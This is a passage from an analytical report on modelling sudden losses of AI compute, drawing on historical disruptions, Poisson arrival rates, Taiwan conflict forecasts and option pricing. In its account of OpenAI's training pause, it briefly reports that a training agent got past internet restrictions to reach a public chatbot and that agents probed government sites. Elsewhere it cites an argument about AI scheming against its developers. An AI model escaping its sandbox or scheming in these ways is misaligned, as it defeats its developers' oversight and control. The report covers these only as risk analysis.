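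The reversion speed, κ, is 2.5, so half of any gap closes in about 3.3 months (the paper gives 2.8). A year after a jump that doubled the price, the price would be only about 6% above its usual path. In Merton's model, a jump never fades and uncertainty keeps growing. With these volatility and jump values, the standard deviation of the log price after three years would be about 0.27 with mean reversion, compared with 1.06 without it.

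Xing runs 10,000 simulations of 2026 to 2028. About 15% contain at least one price rise of more than 100%, and about 3% contain a more than fivefold swing from peak to trough. In the baseline scenario, futures reduce the standard deviation of a company's annual token costs from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Across three scenarios, the reduction ranges from 62% to 78%.

These results do not seem to follow from the listed parameters alone. With a starting price of $2 per million tokens, they imply a standard deviation of only about $0.50 after a year and an average price that mostly keeps falling. Xing reports a U-shaped average price, so the simulations probably include a surge in demand that the parameter table omits. Xing describes the parameters as calibrated but shows no fit to past prices.

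The token price can jump without a loss of compute. A popular new application, for example, could double the price while every chip kept running and the compute stock kept growing. A loss of compute would also raise the price, so a downward jump in K(t) corresponds to an upward jump in X. The size of the price jump would depend on how strongly demand responds to price. If a 1% price rise reduces demand by 1%, halving the supply doubles the price. If it reduces demand by only 0.5%, the price quadruples. Someone who saw only the price could not distinguish a moderate loss under weakly responsive demand from a large loss under strongly responsive demand, or either of them from a rise in demand.

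The arrival rate of three jumps a year does not apply to compute either, because it measures how often prices jump, not how often disasters destroy chips. Mean reversion could still be useful in a compute model because it can represent a loss that fades when production survives. The long-term level would then have to rise with the compute trend, and the jumps would have to be downward.

### Losses caused by AI

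The equation closest to a downward jump-diffusion comes from research on insurance. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want to estimate the damage that advanced AI might cause, including disasters that nobody has yet imagined. For each type of risk, they write:

X(t) = αt + σW(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

This is almost the same as the equation for log compute, but X measures the consequences of AI disasters, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. The equation does not include compute. The losses can follow any distribution with a finite mean, and the paper gives no numerical estimates of their size or frequency.

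Carpenter and colleagues argue that a constant, memoryless arrival rate may suit an AI system scheming against its developers, because such a system would avoid revealing when it will act. That argument does not apply to earthquakes or market crashes, so a constant rate in a compute model would need a different justification.

Their method for filling in the missing numbers is easier to transfer. One group writes detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate group of insurance experts estimates the probability and cost of each. Analysts who rely only on past events tend to underestimate the total because they leave out most of the disasters that have not happened yet. If they have probability π of recognising an unprecedented risk, they miss on average a share 1 − π of its expected cost. The same applies to compute, which has never suddenly halved. Separating the two groups reduces some errors,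 but the experts' estimates may still be inaccurate, and nobody can check them until a disaster happens.

### Which features each model has

A jump-diffusion model of sudden drops in compute needs a growing compute stock, ordinary fluctuations, losses of random size at random dates, and a description of what happens after a loss.

| Model | What jumps | Direction | Random dates and sizes | Ordinary fluctuations | After the jump |
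|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Software quality | Up | Dates; sizes in some versions | No | Improvements arrive faster |
| Wachter and Wachter | AI-sector productivity | Up | Dates only | No | Investment surges |
| Simulation of lost compute | Compute | Down | Neither | No | New chips replace losses if production survives |
| Crosier and colleagues | Electricity demand and supply | Up | Both for demand, dates only for supply | No | The addition is permanent |
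| Xing | Token price | Mostly up | Both | Yes | The jump fades within months |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Damage caused by AI | Down | Both | Yes | The loss is permanent |

The model from Carpenter and colleagues has the right equation but does not include compute or any numbers. The simulation of lost compute tracks compute and models its recovery in detail, but includes no probabilities. A forecaster could combine the two by drawing the dates and sizes of losses from a compound Poisson process and running each loss through the simulation. The software model from Li and colleagues could then replace steady software progress with random improvements.

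The combined model would still need an arrival rate for large losses of compute, which none of the six provides. If each loss delayed progress by one to five years, as in the simulation of lost compute, and one occurred every twenty years on average, losses during a five-year period would add an average of 3 to 15 months of delay. With one every hundred years, the average would be about 18 days to 3 months.

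## What past disruptions show about size, frequency and recovery

The best-measured past disruptions in computing are informative about how large a sudden loss can be and how quickly it reverses. They are much less useful for estimating the arrival rate, which is how often losses happen, because people chose to study these episodes after something went wrong.

### Four disruptions to computing

| Episode | What fell | Largest fall | Recovery | Type of shock |
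|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Bitcoin mining ban, 2021 | Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 53% in smoothed data, at least 70% in daily data | About six months from the low | Interruption, as machines moved abroad |
| Thai floods, 2011 | Hard drives shipped per quarter | 30% | About three quarters | Production loss |
| Strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, 2026 | Cloud capacity in Bahrain and the UAE | Bahrain region and one of three UAE zones; share of world compute unknown | None at those sites | Stock loss |
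| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Training of one company's most capable models | 100% | At most 11 days | Pause |

#### Bitcoin's computing power

The Bitcoin case is the closest precedent for a sudden halving of a worldwide stock of computing power. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger. Their combined speed is the hash rate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). China began cracking down on mining in May 2021, and the hash rate fell 53%, from a record of about 180 EH/s to 85 EH/s, according to Fortune (2021).

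Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a much lower minimum of 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June. It also describes the 193.64 EH/s reached on 21 December as almost the level before the ban, which implies a fall of at least 70%. Smoothing probably explains the difference between this minimum and the figure of 85, which matches a seven-day average in cryptonewz's *Bitcoin Hashrate Close to Full Recovery After China’s Mining Ban*. Analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly the network finds blocks. The network normally finds about 144 a day, and chance alone moves a one-day estimate by around 8%, or more when blocks are slow.

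The smoothed figure is the better guide to how much computing power went offline, and the choice of figure changes the estimated recovery time. If AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take ten months to make up a permanent loss of 53% and 16 months to make up one of 70%.

Bitcoin's hash rate recovered because most of the machines survived. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) attributes the recovery to shipped machines arriving at their destinations, mainly the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada. The supply of electricity limited the pace. The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash* reports that one Chinese company, Bit Mining, moved fewer than 10,000 of its more than 50,000 machines to Kazakhstan in two months. Between early July and late December the hash rate still grew fast enough to multiply nearly sixfold in a year, which would be hard to explain by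 new machines alone.

Some mining machines may never have left China. The country's reported hash rate was zero in July and August, then 30.47 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers such a fast recovery physically unlikely and suspects that miners had been hiding their location. It adds that its location data are least reliable during such sudden shocks. A government ban on AI training could cause the same measurement problem, since chip owners would have similar reasons to hide their chips.

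AI chips would probably take longer to move than Bitcoin mining machines. A mining machine needs little more than power and an internet connection, whereas large training runs need thousands of chips in one place with fast links between them. The Bitcoin recovery is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate of how AI compute would recover.

#### Hard drives after the Thai floods

Thailand made about 40% of the world's hard drives in the first half of 2011. The market research firm IDC estimated that floods there later that year directly disrupted at least 25% of world production. Semiconductor Digest (2012) reported that shipments from the five largest makers fell 30% in one quarter, to 123.3 million drives. Western Digital's shipments fell 51%, while Seagate's fell only 8%, because its Thai factory was outside the flooded area.

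In CIE, the research firm IHS forecast that shipments would grow by 13%, 14% and 11% in the next three quarters and return to their old level by the third quarter of 2012. IHS later said that the industry had recovered fully within a year, according to TechPowerUp's *Hard Drive Shipments Rebound to Record Level in 2012* (2012). But Eddy (2012) reported in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* that IHS did not expect prices to return to pre-flood levels until 2014.

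Existing drives kept working, so the number of drives in use never fell by close to 30%. Under IHS's forecast, the total shortfall equals about 60% of one quarter's normal output, or roughly 4% of all drives in use if drives last four years.

The same disruption would affect AI compute more because so much of it is new. Suppose chip production fell short of plan by 30%, 21% and 10% in three successive quarters and then returned to its old schedule. With growth of 2.5-fold a year and no retirements, the compute stock would fall to about 9% below trend while still growing throughout. Fitting a jump-diffusion model to the stock would probably not show a shock.

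IDC noted that manufacturers first restored the supply of drives for servers and storage systems, because these were only 7–8% of output and earned higher margins. Makers of personal computers therefore bore most of the shortage. AI chips are also very profitable, so they might get the same priority if some suitable factories survived.

In both the Thai floods and China's Bitcoin mining ban, the size of the fall was close to the affected country's share of the industry. Estimates of China's share of Bitcoin mining before the ban range from 44% to about two-thirds, and the hash rate fell by about half. This suggests that we can estimate the size of a shock to AI from the share of chips and factories in the affected place. By that reasoning, losing TSMC, which has about 90% of its part of the supply chain, would be far worse than the Thai floods.

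#### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in March 2026. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. In a March statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS described two of the three UAE zones as significantly impaired and one facility in Bahrain as affected, and further strikes followed.

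For six months, a forecaster could not have known whether to record the damage to AWS's data centers as an interruption or a permanent loss. AWS first reported a temporary power shutdown after "objects" caused a fire. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later reported that repairs would take months. In September, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline.

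This is a documented stock loss, but nobody has published the number of AI chips involved. The surviving fraction of world compute is therefore unknown, though it was probably very close to one. If the sites held 1% of the world's AI compute, an arbitrary figure for illustration, about four days of normal growth would replace that compute.

The strikes did not stop Amazon from investing either. It reported spending $66.1 billion more on property and equipment in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. This loss left the supply of new compute intact, though larger losses might frighten investors more.

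#### OpenAI's training pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on October 1 after the company fixed several flaws. The interruption therefore lasted 11 days for the affected run and probably less for the others.

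The pause did not destroy any chips or delay any deliveries. It set back OpenAI's next models by at most about 11 days, and perhaps less, because researchers could plan experiments and fix software in the meantime. The world's compute stock grows by about 2.8% in 11 days, which is less than its assumed random fluctuation in a month.

The episode shows that development can stop abruptly while compute keeps growing. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expects more. A model of K(t) should leave out such pauses, though a model of capability might include them as frequent, short interruptions.

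### National economic disasters

Economists have much longer records for countries. Barro's data cover 35 countries over the twentieth century and include 60 falls of at least 15% in output per person. Dividing 60 by 3,500 country-years gives a rate of 1.7% a year. The falls range from 15% to 64% and average 29%. Barro and Ursua use longer records and a threshold of 10%, which raises the rate to nearly 4% a year and lowers the average fall to a little over 20%.

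Adjusted for the size of the loss, these rates are well below the one in the reference example. Under the power law that Barro and Jin fitted to disaster sizes, about 2.5% of falls above 10% reach 50%. Falls above 10% occur at a rate of nearly 4% a year, which gives roughly one halving per thousand country-years, compared with a loss of at least half every 40 years in the reference example. AI chips are much more concentrated than a national economy, so a higher rate is plausible, but the economic data provide no support for that particular number.

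The data also fit poorly with an instantaneous jump. In the Great Depression, one of Barro's disasters, US output per person fell 31% over four years, from 1929 to 1933. Barro measures each fall from peak to trough and treats it as a single event. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the average disaster lasts about six years and lowers consumption by roughly 30% at its worst, and that about half of that drop is later reversed.

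Compressing six years into one moment may be a tolerable simplification for a quantity that grows as slowly as consumption, but it is not for AI compute. If a disaster removed 30% of compute relative to trend, spread evenly over six years, log growth would fall from 0.916 to 0.857 a year, or from 2.5-fold to 2.36-fold. Compute would still multiply about 170 times over the period, and a chart would show slightly slower growth rather than a drop.

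The partial recovery matters as much as the speed. A forecaster who treats the 30% fall as a permanent jump uses a log loss of 0.36. If half of the fall reverses, the permanent log loss is about 0.16, so the long-run delay is less than half as long. An instantaneous, permanent jump suits only an event that destroys both chips and the means of replacing them.

### Estimating the arrival rate from a short record

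As far as anyone knows, the world's AI compute has never suddenly dropped by a large amount. Deep learning on graphics chips has been important for about 15 years, so we can treat the record as 15 years without such a drop.

If shocks arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in 15 years is exp(−15λ). That is 86% for λ = 0.01, 47% for λ = 0.05 and 22% for λ = 0.10. An empty record is therefore quite likely under rates that differ tenfold. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance:

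exp(−15λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/15 = 0.20

The record is thus compatible with a risk between almost zero and one shock every five years. Lowering the upper bound to 0.05 shocks a year, the rate in the reference example, would take 60 years without a shock. The consistent figures behind the 2.5-fold growth rate cover only about two and a half years, and on their own they give an upper bound of 1.2 shocks a year.

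A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the forecaster believes before seeing the data, and updates it. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone with little information. For a Poisson rate it is proportional to 1/√λ. After n shocks in T years, the updated distribution is a gamma distribution with mean:

(n + 0.5)/T

| Qualifying shocks in 15 years | Estimated mean of λ | Central 95% range | Chance of a shock in the next five years |
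|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | Almost zero to 0.17 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.007 to 0.31 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.43 | 51% |

Counting one event instead of none triples the estimate, so two forecasters with the same history will get very different answers if they disagree about whether a borderline case counts. The estimate also depends strongly on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every value of λ as equally likely, gives a mean of 0.067 after no events, twice the Jeffreys figure.

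The short record is adequate for forecasting the typical level of compute but not for estimating the risk of a serious setback. With the reference example's losses, raising the annual shock rate λ from 0.033 to 0.20 lowers average growth only from about 2.44-fold to 2.17-fold a year, but it raises the chance of at least one shock within five years from 15% to 63%.

Even these wide ranges depend on the assumption that the next five years will resemble the past 15. AI chips have become far more valuable and militarily important since 2012, so a year without disruptions then is weak evidence about the chance of an attack now. Arrival rates based on judgement can account for such changes, unlike those based on a simple count.

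### What counts as a shock

An arrival rate is meaningful only with a threshold for the size of loss it counts. Suppose shocks of all sizes arrive 0.05 times a year and their log losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.693. Losses above 10% then arrive 0.043 times a year, losses above 50% arrive 0.018 times a year, and losses above 90% arrive 0.0018 times a year, or about once in 550 years.

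Counts from recent AI history vary just as much with the definition of an event. If any halt in a leading company's training qualifies, OpenAI alone had two in 2026. If the event has to be a permanent wartime loss of data centres, there has been at least one in 15 years, from the Gulf strikes, and the estimated λ is 0.10. If it has to remove a tenth of the world's AI compute, there have been none, and the estimate is 0.033.

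The jump-size distribution has to use the same threshold as the frequency estimate. It would be a serious error to count the Gulf strikes as a shock, get λ = 0.10, and then give each shock a median loss of half the compute stock. The model would then predict a loss of about that size every ten years because of an event that probably had no visible effect on the world's total compute.

A lower threshold gives more events to count, but it makes the result depend more on the assumed distribution. With no loss above 10% in 15 years, the upper bound for losses of that size is 0.20 a year. Under the exponential distribution, 43% of them would destroy more than half of the stock, so the upper bound for a halving would be 0.086 a year. This is lower than the 0.20 obtained by counting halvings directly only because of the assumed distribution of loss sizes.

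The definition of a shock should also specify the data series and how long a fall must last. With a threshold of 60%, China's mining ban counts as a shock in the daily data but not in the weekly average. If a fall had to last at least a year, the ban would not count in either series.

The period should also be chosen in advance. Over 2026 up to early December, the rate of halts is about two a year. Measuring only a three-month period chosen to include both halts would give a rate of eight a year. The choice of comparable industries has the same bias. The table includes Bitcoin mining and hard drives because they suffered large disruptions, and it omits dozens of industries that did not, so counting disruptions across these cases would greatly exaggerate λ.

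### How the data can hide a jump or create one

Hard-drive shipments fell 30% in the last quarter of 2011 but only 4.5% for the year, according to IDC figures in eWeek. Even the 4.5% fall was partly due to a natural disaster in Japan. The annual total combines one bad quarter with three fairly normal ones, so fitting a model to annual data would reveal nothing unusual.

Fast growth makes the problem worse for AI compute. If compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a shock that permanently halves the stock at any point in the year still leaves it 25% higher at the end of the year than at the start (2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25). Annual data therefore show slower growth rather than a fall. If the shock comes mid-year and leaves chip production intact, compute grows 1.7-fold that year and about 3.2-fold the next. An analyst could easily mistake that pattern for a gap between two generations of chips.

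In annual data, a slowdown can also look like a jump. If an investment crash halves the growth rate for a year, compute grows 1.58-fold instead of 2.5-fold. A single shock that destroys 37% of the stock in one day gives the same annual figure. Monthly data would separate the two, because the crash reduces growth from about 8% to 4% in every month, while the shock affects only one month.

Quarterly averages create another distortion, because they can make one sudden drop look like a steady decline over two quarters. If a constant stock halves in the middle of a quarter, its average for that quarter is 25% below the previous quarter's, and the next quarter's average is another 33% lower.

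#### Why more frequent data do not reveal λ

More frequent data solve the problem of dating a jump but not the problem of estimating how often jumps occur. Merton (1976), in *The Impact on Option Pricing of Specification Error*, considers an investor who estimates a share's variance from a fixed period of length T, using observations spaced h apart. If the price has no jumps, the investor can make the estimate as accurate as desired by moving from quarterly to monthly to daily prices. If it has jumps with mean log size zero and standard deviation δ, the variance of the estimate is:

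(3λδ⁴ + 2h(λδ² + σ²)²)/T

As h shrinks, the second term disappears but the first remains, and only a longer observation period reduces it. Daily prices show precisely when each jump occurred, but they don't add any jumps to the record.

The same reasoning applies to compute, except that the average jump is a loss, so λE(J⁴) replaces 3λδ⁴. In the reference example, jumps add λE(J²) = 0.0285 a year to the variance of log compute. After 15 years of perfect, continuous measurements, the standard error of that figure would be:

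√(0.05 × 0.5145/15) = 0.041

The error is larger than the quantity being estimated. Measuring the world's chips daily instead of quarterly would improve the estimate of σ but would barely reduce the uncertainty about shocks.

Merton also shows how an analyst who does not expect jumps can misread them. Periods with several jumps look volatile and others look calm, so the analyst concludes that the variance changes over time when all the parameters are constant. The variance even seems to return towards a long-run average. With σ = 0.15, five years without a jump give an estimated volatility of about 0.15, while five years with one halving give about 0.34. Someone fitting a model without jumps would think the AI industry had become more than twice as volatile.

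#### Why fitted parameters can be misleading

Rare large losses and frequent small ones can produce the same variance. Halving compute once every twenty years adds as much to the variance of log compute as losing about 10% every five months. Merton notes that if jumps become ever smaller and more frequent while their total variance stays the same, the process approaches Brownian motion. Distinguishing rare large losses from frequent small ones requires skewness and other measures of the tails, which take even longer to estimate than variance because they depend on the rarest events.

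Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting jump-diffusion models, chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. In Merton's model with normally distributed log jumps, no such values exist. An analyst with monthly data could set the drift to match one month's growth exactly and shrink σ towards zero. The probability density for that month then rises without limit, while large and frequent jumps account for all the other months. The likelihood is therefore unbounded, and the resulting estimates of σ and λ are useless.

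Setting a minimum value for σ prevents this, as does fixing the jump distribution in advance. Fixing the distribution is reasonable for compute because the data contain no large jump from which to estimate it. Either choice makes the result depend partly on the analyst's assumptions, so it is worth reporting how much the result changes under different assumptions.

Information from outside the time series is often more useful than a better statistical method. In early July 2021, an analyst looking only at Bitcoin's hash rate could not have known whether half of the world's mining machines were scrap or in transit. The analyst could have learned this from news reports and shipping records, and so judged whether the loss would last for months or be permanent.

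## Arrival rates taken from forecasts and market prices

Forecasters and investors can consider dangers that have not yet caused a loss, such as China's military build-up around Taiwan. But forecasters usually give a probability over several years, and a jump-diffusion model needs an annual rate.

### From a probability to a rate

A forecaster who gives a probability P of at least one shock in T years implies that the chance of none is 1 − P. Setting this equal to exp(−λT), the chance under a constant rate, gives:

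λ = −ln(1 − P)/T

A 10% chance of a shock within one year gives λ = 0.105. Dividing P by T gives nearly the same answer when P is small, but underestimates the rate when P is large, because some of the periods that contain a shock contain more than one.

The formula gives only the average rate over the period, not how the risk changes within it. A 10% chance spread over five years and a 10% chance confined to the fifth year both give a rate of 0.021 per year, but only the first should affect a three-year forecast.

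Extrapolating the rate beyond the period it was estimated for can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero, because a rival government may have no intention of attacking. The chance of a shock within five years is then 20%, which converts to a constant rate of 0.044 per year. Over 20 years, that rate gives a 58% chance of a shock, but the forecaster's beliefs imply 43%. The figures differ because each year without a shock makes it more likely that λ is zero, and a constant rate doesn't account for this.

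### A 2023 forecast of derailment

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, five of which involve avoiding a "derailment". They also gave a second set of odds for 2100.

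| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Rate per year to 2043 | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 0.018 | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.005 | 95% |
| War | 70% | 0.018 | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 0.005 | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 0.003 | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 0.049 | 72% |

Multiplying the chances of avoidance is the same as adding the rates, which total 0.049. This is almost exactly the 0.05 in the reference example, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support that figure. Regulation and delay caused by AI, including early AGIs advising people to slow down, don't necessarily remove any chips. War, pandemics and depression alone give a 60% chance of avoidance, or a rate of 0.026.

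The rates in the table cover only events that would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would cause a missed deadline at 75%, which gives the 30% risk in the table. The implied arrival rate is 0.026 a year for all severe wars and 0.018 a year for those that would cause a missed deadline. They also put the chance of a depression at about 10% and assume that half of depressions would cause a long enough delay.

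The annual rate depends heavily on the deadline. In the 2100 column, a 72% chance of avoiding derailment over 77 years converts to 0.0043 a year, about an eleventh of the rate to 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that even a delay of decades would leave time to finish before 2100, whereas a delay of a few years could be decisive for the tight 2043 deadline. They do not expect wars to become as rare as the lower rate would suggest. A jump-diffusion should therefore use the 0.026 for severe wars, give each war a size, and use the simulation to determine which deadlines are missed. Using the 0.018 would count the effect of the delay twice.

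The war estimate also depends on how far AI advances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lean towards about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raise their overall estimate to 40% because a country might attack a rival that was close to AGI. In their view, the arrival rate rises with capability, so a model with a constant λ would put too little of the risk in the years of fastest progress.

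#### The wider forecast since 2023

The forecast has 16 years left, but one of its most pessimistic steps already looks wrong. In that step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run. Their best guide to the computing power required was the human brain, which they estimated at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so one human equivalent would need 100,000 to a million of them. Dean put the world's total at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, enough to run between 10 and 100 human equivalents.

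AI agents now complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours, and each copy runs on a tiny fraction of that hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude in either direction, so these systems fall within their range, near its optimistic end. But the definition of transformative AGI also covers physical work, and AI could take over most office work long before robots are cheap and capable enough to meet that definition.

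The evidence on chip production is mixed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gave a 46% chance of building enough chip and power capacity, and measured chip capacity in silicon wafers. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that wafer shipments rose only 5.4% in 2025 while chip revenue rose 22%. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* projects that annual revenue will pass $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2027. So far, revenue per wafer has grown much faster than the number of wafers. Slow wafer growth is a problem for the forecast only if AGI needs as many wafers as the estimate based on the brain suggests.

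Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that the odds of derailment should fall if transformative AGI comes much earlier than they expected. This could happen even if the annual risk of war stayed the same, because there would be fewer years in which a war could start, and a delay of a few years would no longer push AGI past 2043.

### Forecasts of conflict over Taiwan

Taiwan matters most for chip supply, and forecasters have published many probabilities of a conflict there. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected early estimates, including a median of 14% from six superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and forecasts from the site Metaculus.

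More recent figures come mostly from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) records prices on the real-money market Polymarket. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold probabilities of 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. These imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier. The research firm Continuum Economics gives a 10% chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027.

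| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% | 0.030 |
| Metaculus | May 2023 | Invasion by 2030 | 29% | 0.052 |
| Polymarket | 11 April 2026 | Invasion by 31 December 2026 | 9% | 0.13 |
| Manifold | Undated | Invasion in 2028 or 2029, if none earlier | 19% | 0.11 |
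| Continuum Economics | Undated | Invasion or full blockade in 2027 | 10% | 0.11 |

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest. Some of the difference reflects real changes in the situation, but prices also change quickly. The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026) gives the Polymarket price as 7.5% in late April, down from 9% a couple of weeks earlier. Market prices are also least reliable for small probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that when an event is priced at 5%, other traders must bet $19 to match every dollar a manipulator bets on it.

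These forecasters disagree on when the risk is highest. On 11 April, Polymarket traders gave a 4% chance of an invasion by the end of June, 7% by the end of September and 9% by the end of December. The implied annual rate falls from 0.19 in the first period to 0.13 in the second and 0.09 in the third, a larger fall than rounding can explain.

According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), US officials consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, because an anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations and Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They think the risk could rise afterwards if Taiwan's ruling party wins again. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said in March 2026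 that purges of senior officers had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years. A forecaster who accepts these arguments would use a low arrival rate λ until 2028 and a higher one from then on.

#### From a conflict to a loss of chips

The wording of a question can matter more than its probability. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) is about an unauthorised Chinese landing on the Pratas Islands, which Taiwan controls, and the crowd gave it 23%. Forecasters gave 16% for a deadly clash before October 2026 in Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces*. Either event could happen without delaying chip deliveries.

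Even a blockade might not reduce supply much. Polymarket prices *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* at 7%, and any forcible stoppage of commercial traffic that lasts 24 hours would count. Continuum Economics gives a 10–20% chance that China's coast guard will impose a temporary quarantine in 2027, either on all of Taiwan or on just one of its islands.

The rate for compute is the rate of conflicts multiplied by the share of them that would seriously reduce chip supply. The Continuum Economics figure of 0.105 becomes 0.079 if that share is 75%, and 0.026 if it is 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use 75% for severe wars, but their figure refers to missing the 2043 deadline, so it doesn't directly estimate this share. They also list many ways to lose production without a battle at the factories, including sabotage, sanctions and a lack of imported parts, so the share would probably be high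 for an invasion and low for a quarantine.

### How long chip supply would take to recover

A war over Taiwan would mainly cause a production loss, so its effect depends on how long the loss lasts. Published estimates differ enormously:

- *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that estimates 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC.
- Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, estimate at least two to three years to bring replacement production lines into service under an accelerated programme, and consider five years more realistic.
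- ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* predicts that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

These estimates measure different things. A manufacturer could catch up with TSMC's technology without matching its volume, and a new factory may produce few working chips at first. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, told ChinaTalk that new factories would take a few years, and that without Taiwan's engineers their operators would be at least a decade behind. Collins and Erickson also cite the workforce as a reason for choosing five years over three.

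If all AI chip production stopped and later resumed at its previous level, compute would stay behind its old trend by the length of the stoppage. To show how much the disagreement matters, the last column multiplies this delay by the superforecasters' rate of 0.030 and by ten years.

| Length of stoppage | Permanent loss of compute with the same long-run delay | Average delay per decade |
|---|---|---|
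| 20 months | 78% | 6 months |
| 5 years | 99% | 18 months |
| 15 years | 99.9999% | 4.5 years |

The longest estimate is nine times the shortest, a wider gap than between the Taiwan forecasts. A forecaster with limited time would learn more from studying how factories recover than from refining an estimate of the probability of war.

The 15-year figure is probably too pessimistic for AI. It covers all microchips, and AI companies could outbid other buyers for whatever capacity survived. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI companies would have to compete with Apple for it. Deloitte expects generative AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026, which puts their buyers in a much stronger position. Companies are also planning more production outside Taiwan, which would help only once the factories are running. TechInsights, for example, mentions a $55 billion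 chip factory project by SpaceX and Tesla.

### What share and option prices could reveal

Investors in chip companies lose money if they misjudge the risk of war, so share prices should contain some information about it. In May 2023, TSMC's shares cost about 13 times its annual earnings, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took as evidence that an invasion of Taiwan was not both likely and imminent.

The same ratio can give a rough arrival rate. Suppose an invasion would make the shares worthless and arrives at a constant rate λ. If r is the return investors require and a is the growth rate of earnings, the ratio of price to earnings is 1/(r − a + λ). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention 26 as a possible ratio for a safe TSMC, which gives:

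λ = 1/13 − 1/26 = 0.038

Nobody can observe the safe ratio. λ would be 0.014 if that ratio were 16 and 0.052 if it were 40. A low observed ratio could also mean that investors expect slow growth.

Options are more informative because each one pays out only for certain price movements. A put option with an exercise price far below the current share price is worth little unless investors fear a crash. For example, an imaginary contract costs $4 and pays $100 if a chip company's shares are down by at least 60% in a year's time. Ignoring interest, that price corresponds to a 4% chance of such a fall, but this estimate needs two corrections.

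First, ordinary volatility could cause such a fall. With annual volatility of 40%, a share without jumps has a 1.8% chance of ending the year down by 60% or more. Removing that 1.8% leaves a jump rate of about 0.022.

Second, the price includes a premium for risk. In models like Naik and Lee's, the rate that fits option prices is the actual rate multiplied by V^(−γ), where V here is the fraction of investors' consumption left after the shock and γ measures their dislike of risk. If a war cut consumption by 20% and γ were 4, the multiplier would be 0.8^(−4), or about 2.4. The actual rate would then be about 0.009 a year, less than a quarter of the rate first inferred from the $4 price.

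The premium is hard to separate from investors' errors in estimating the risk. In Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026), a senior US diplomat argues that global investors overestimate the chance of a conflict by 2027. If the diplomat is right, option prices include this error as well as the premium, and both make protection more expensive.

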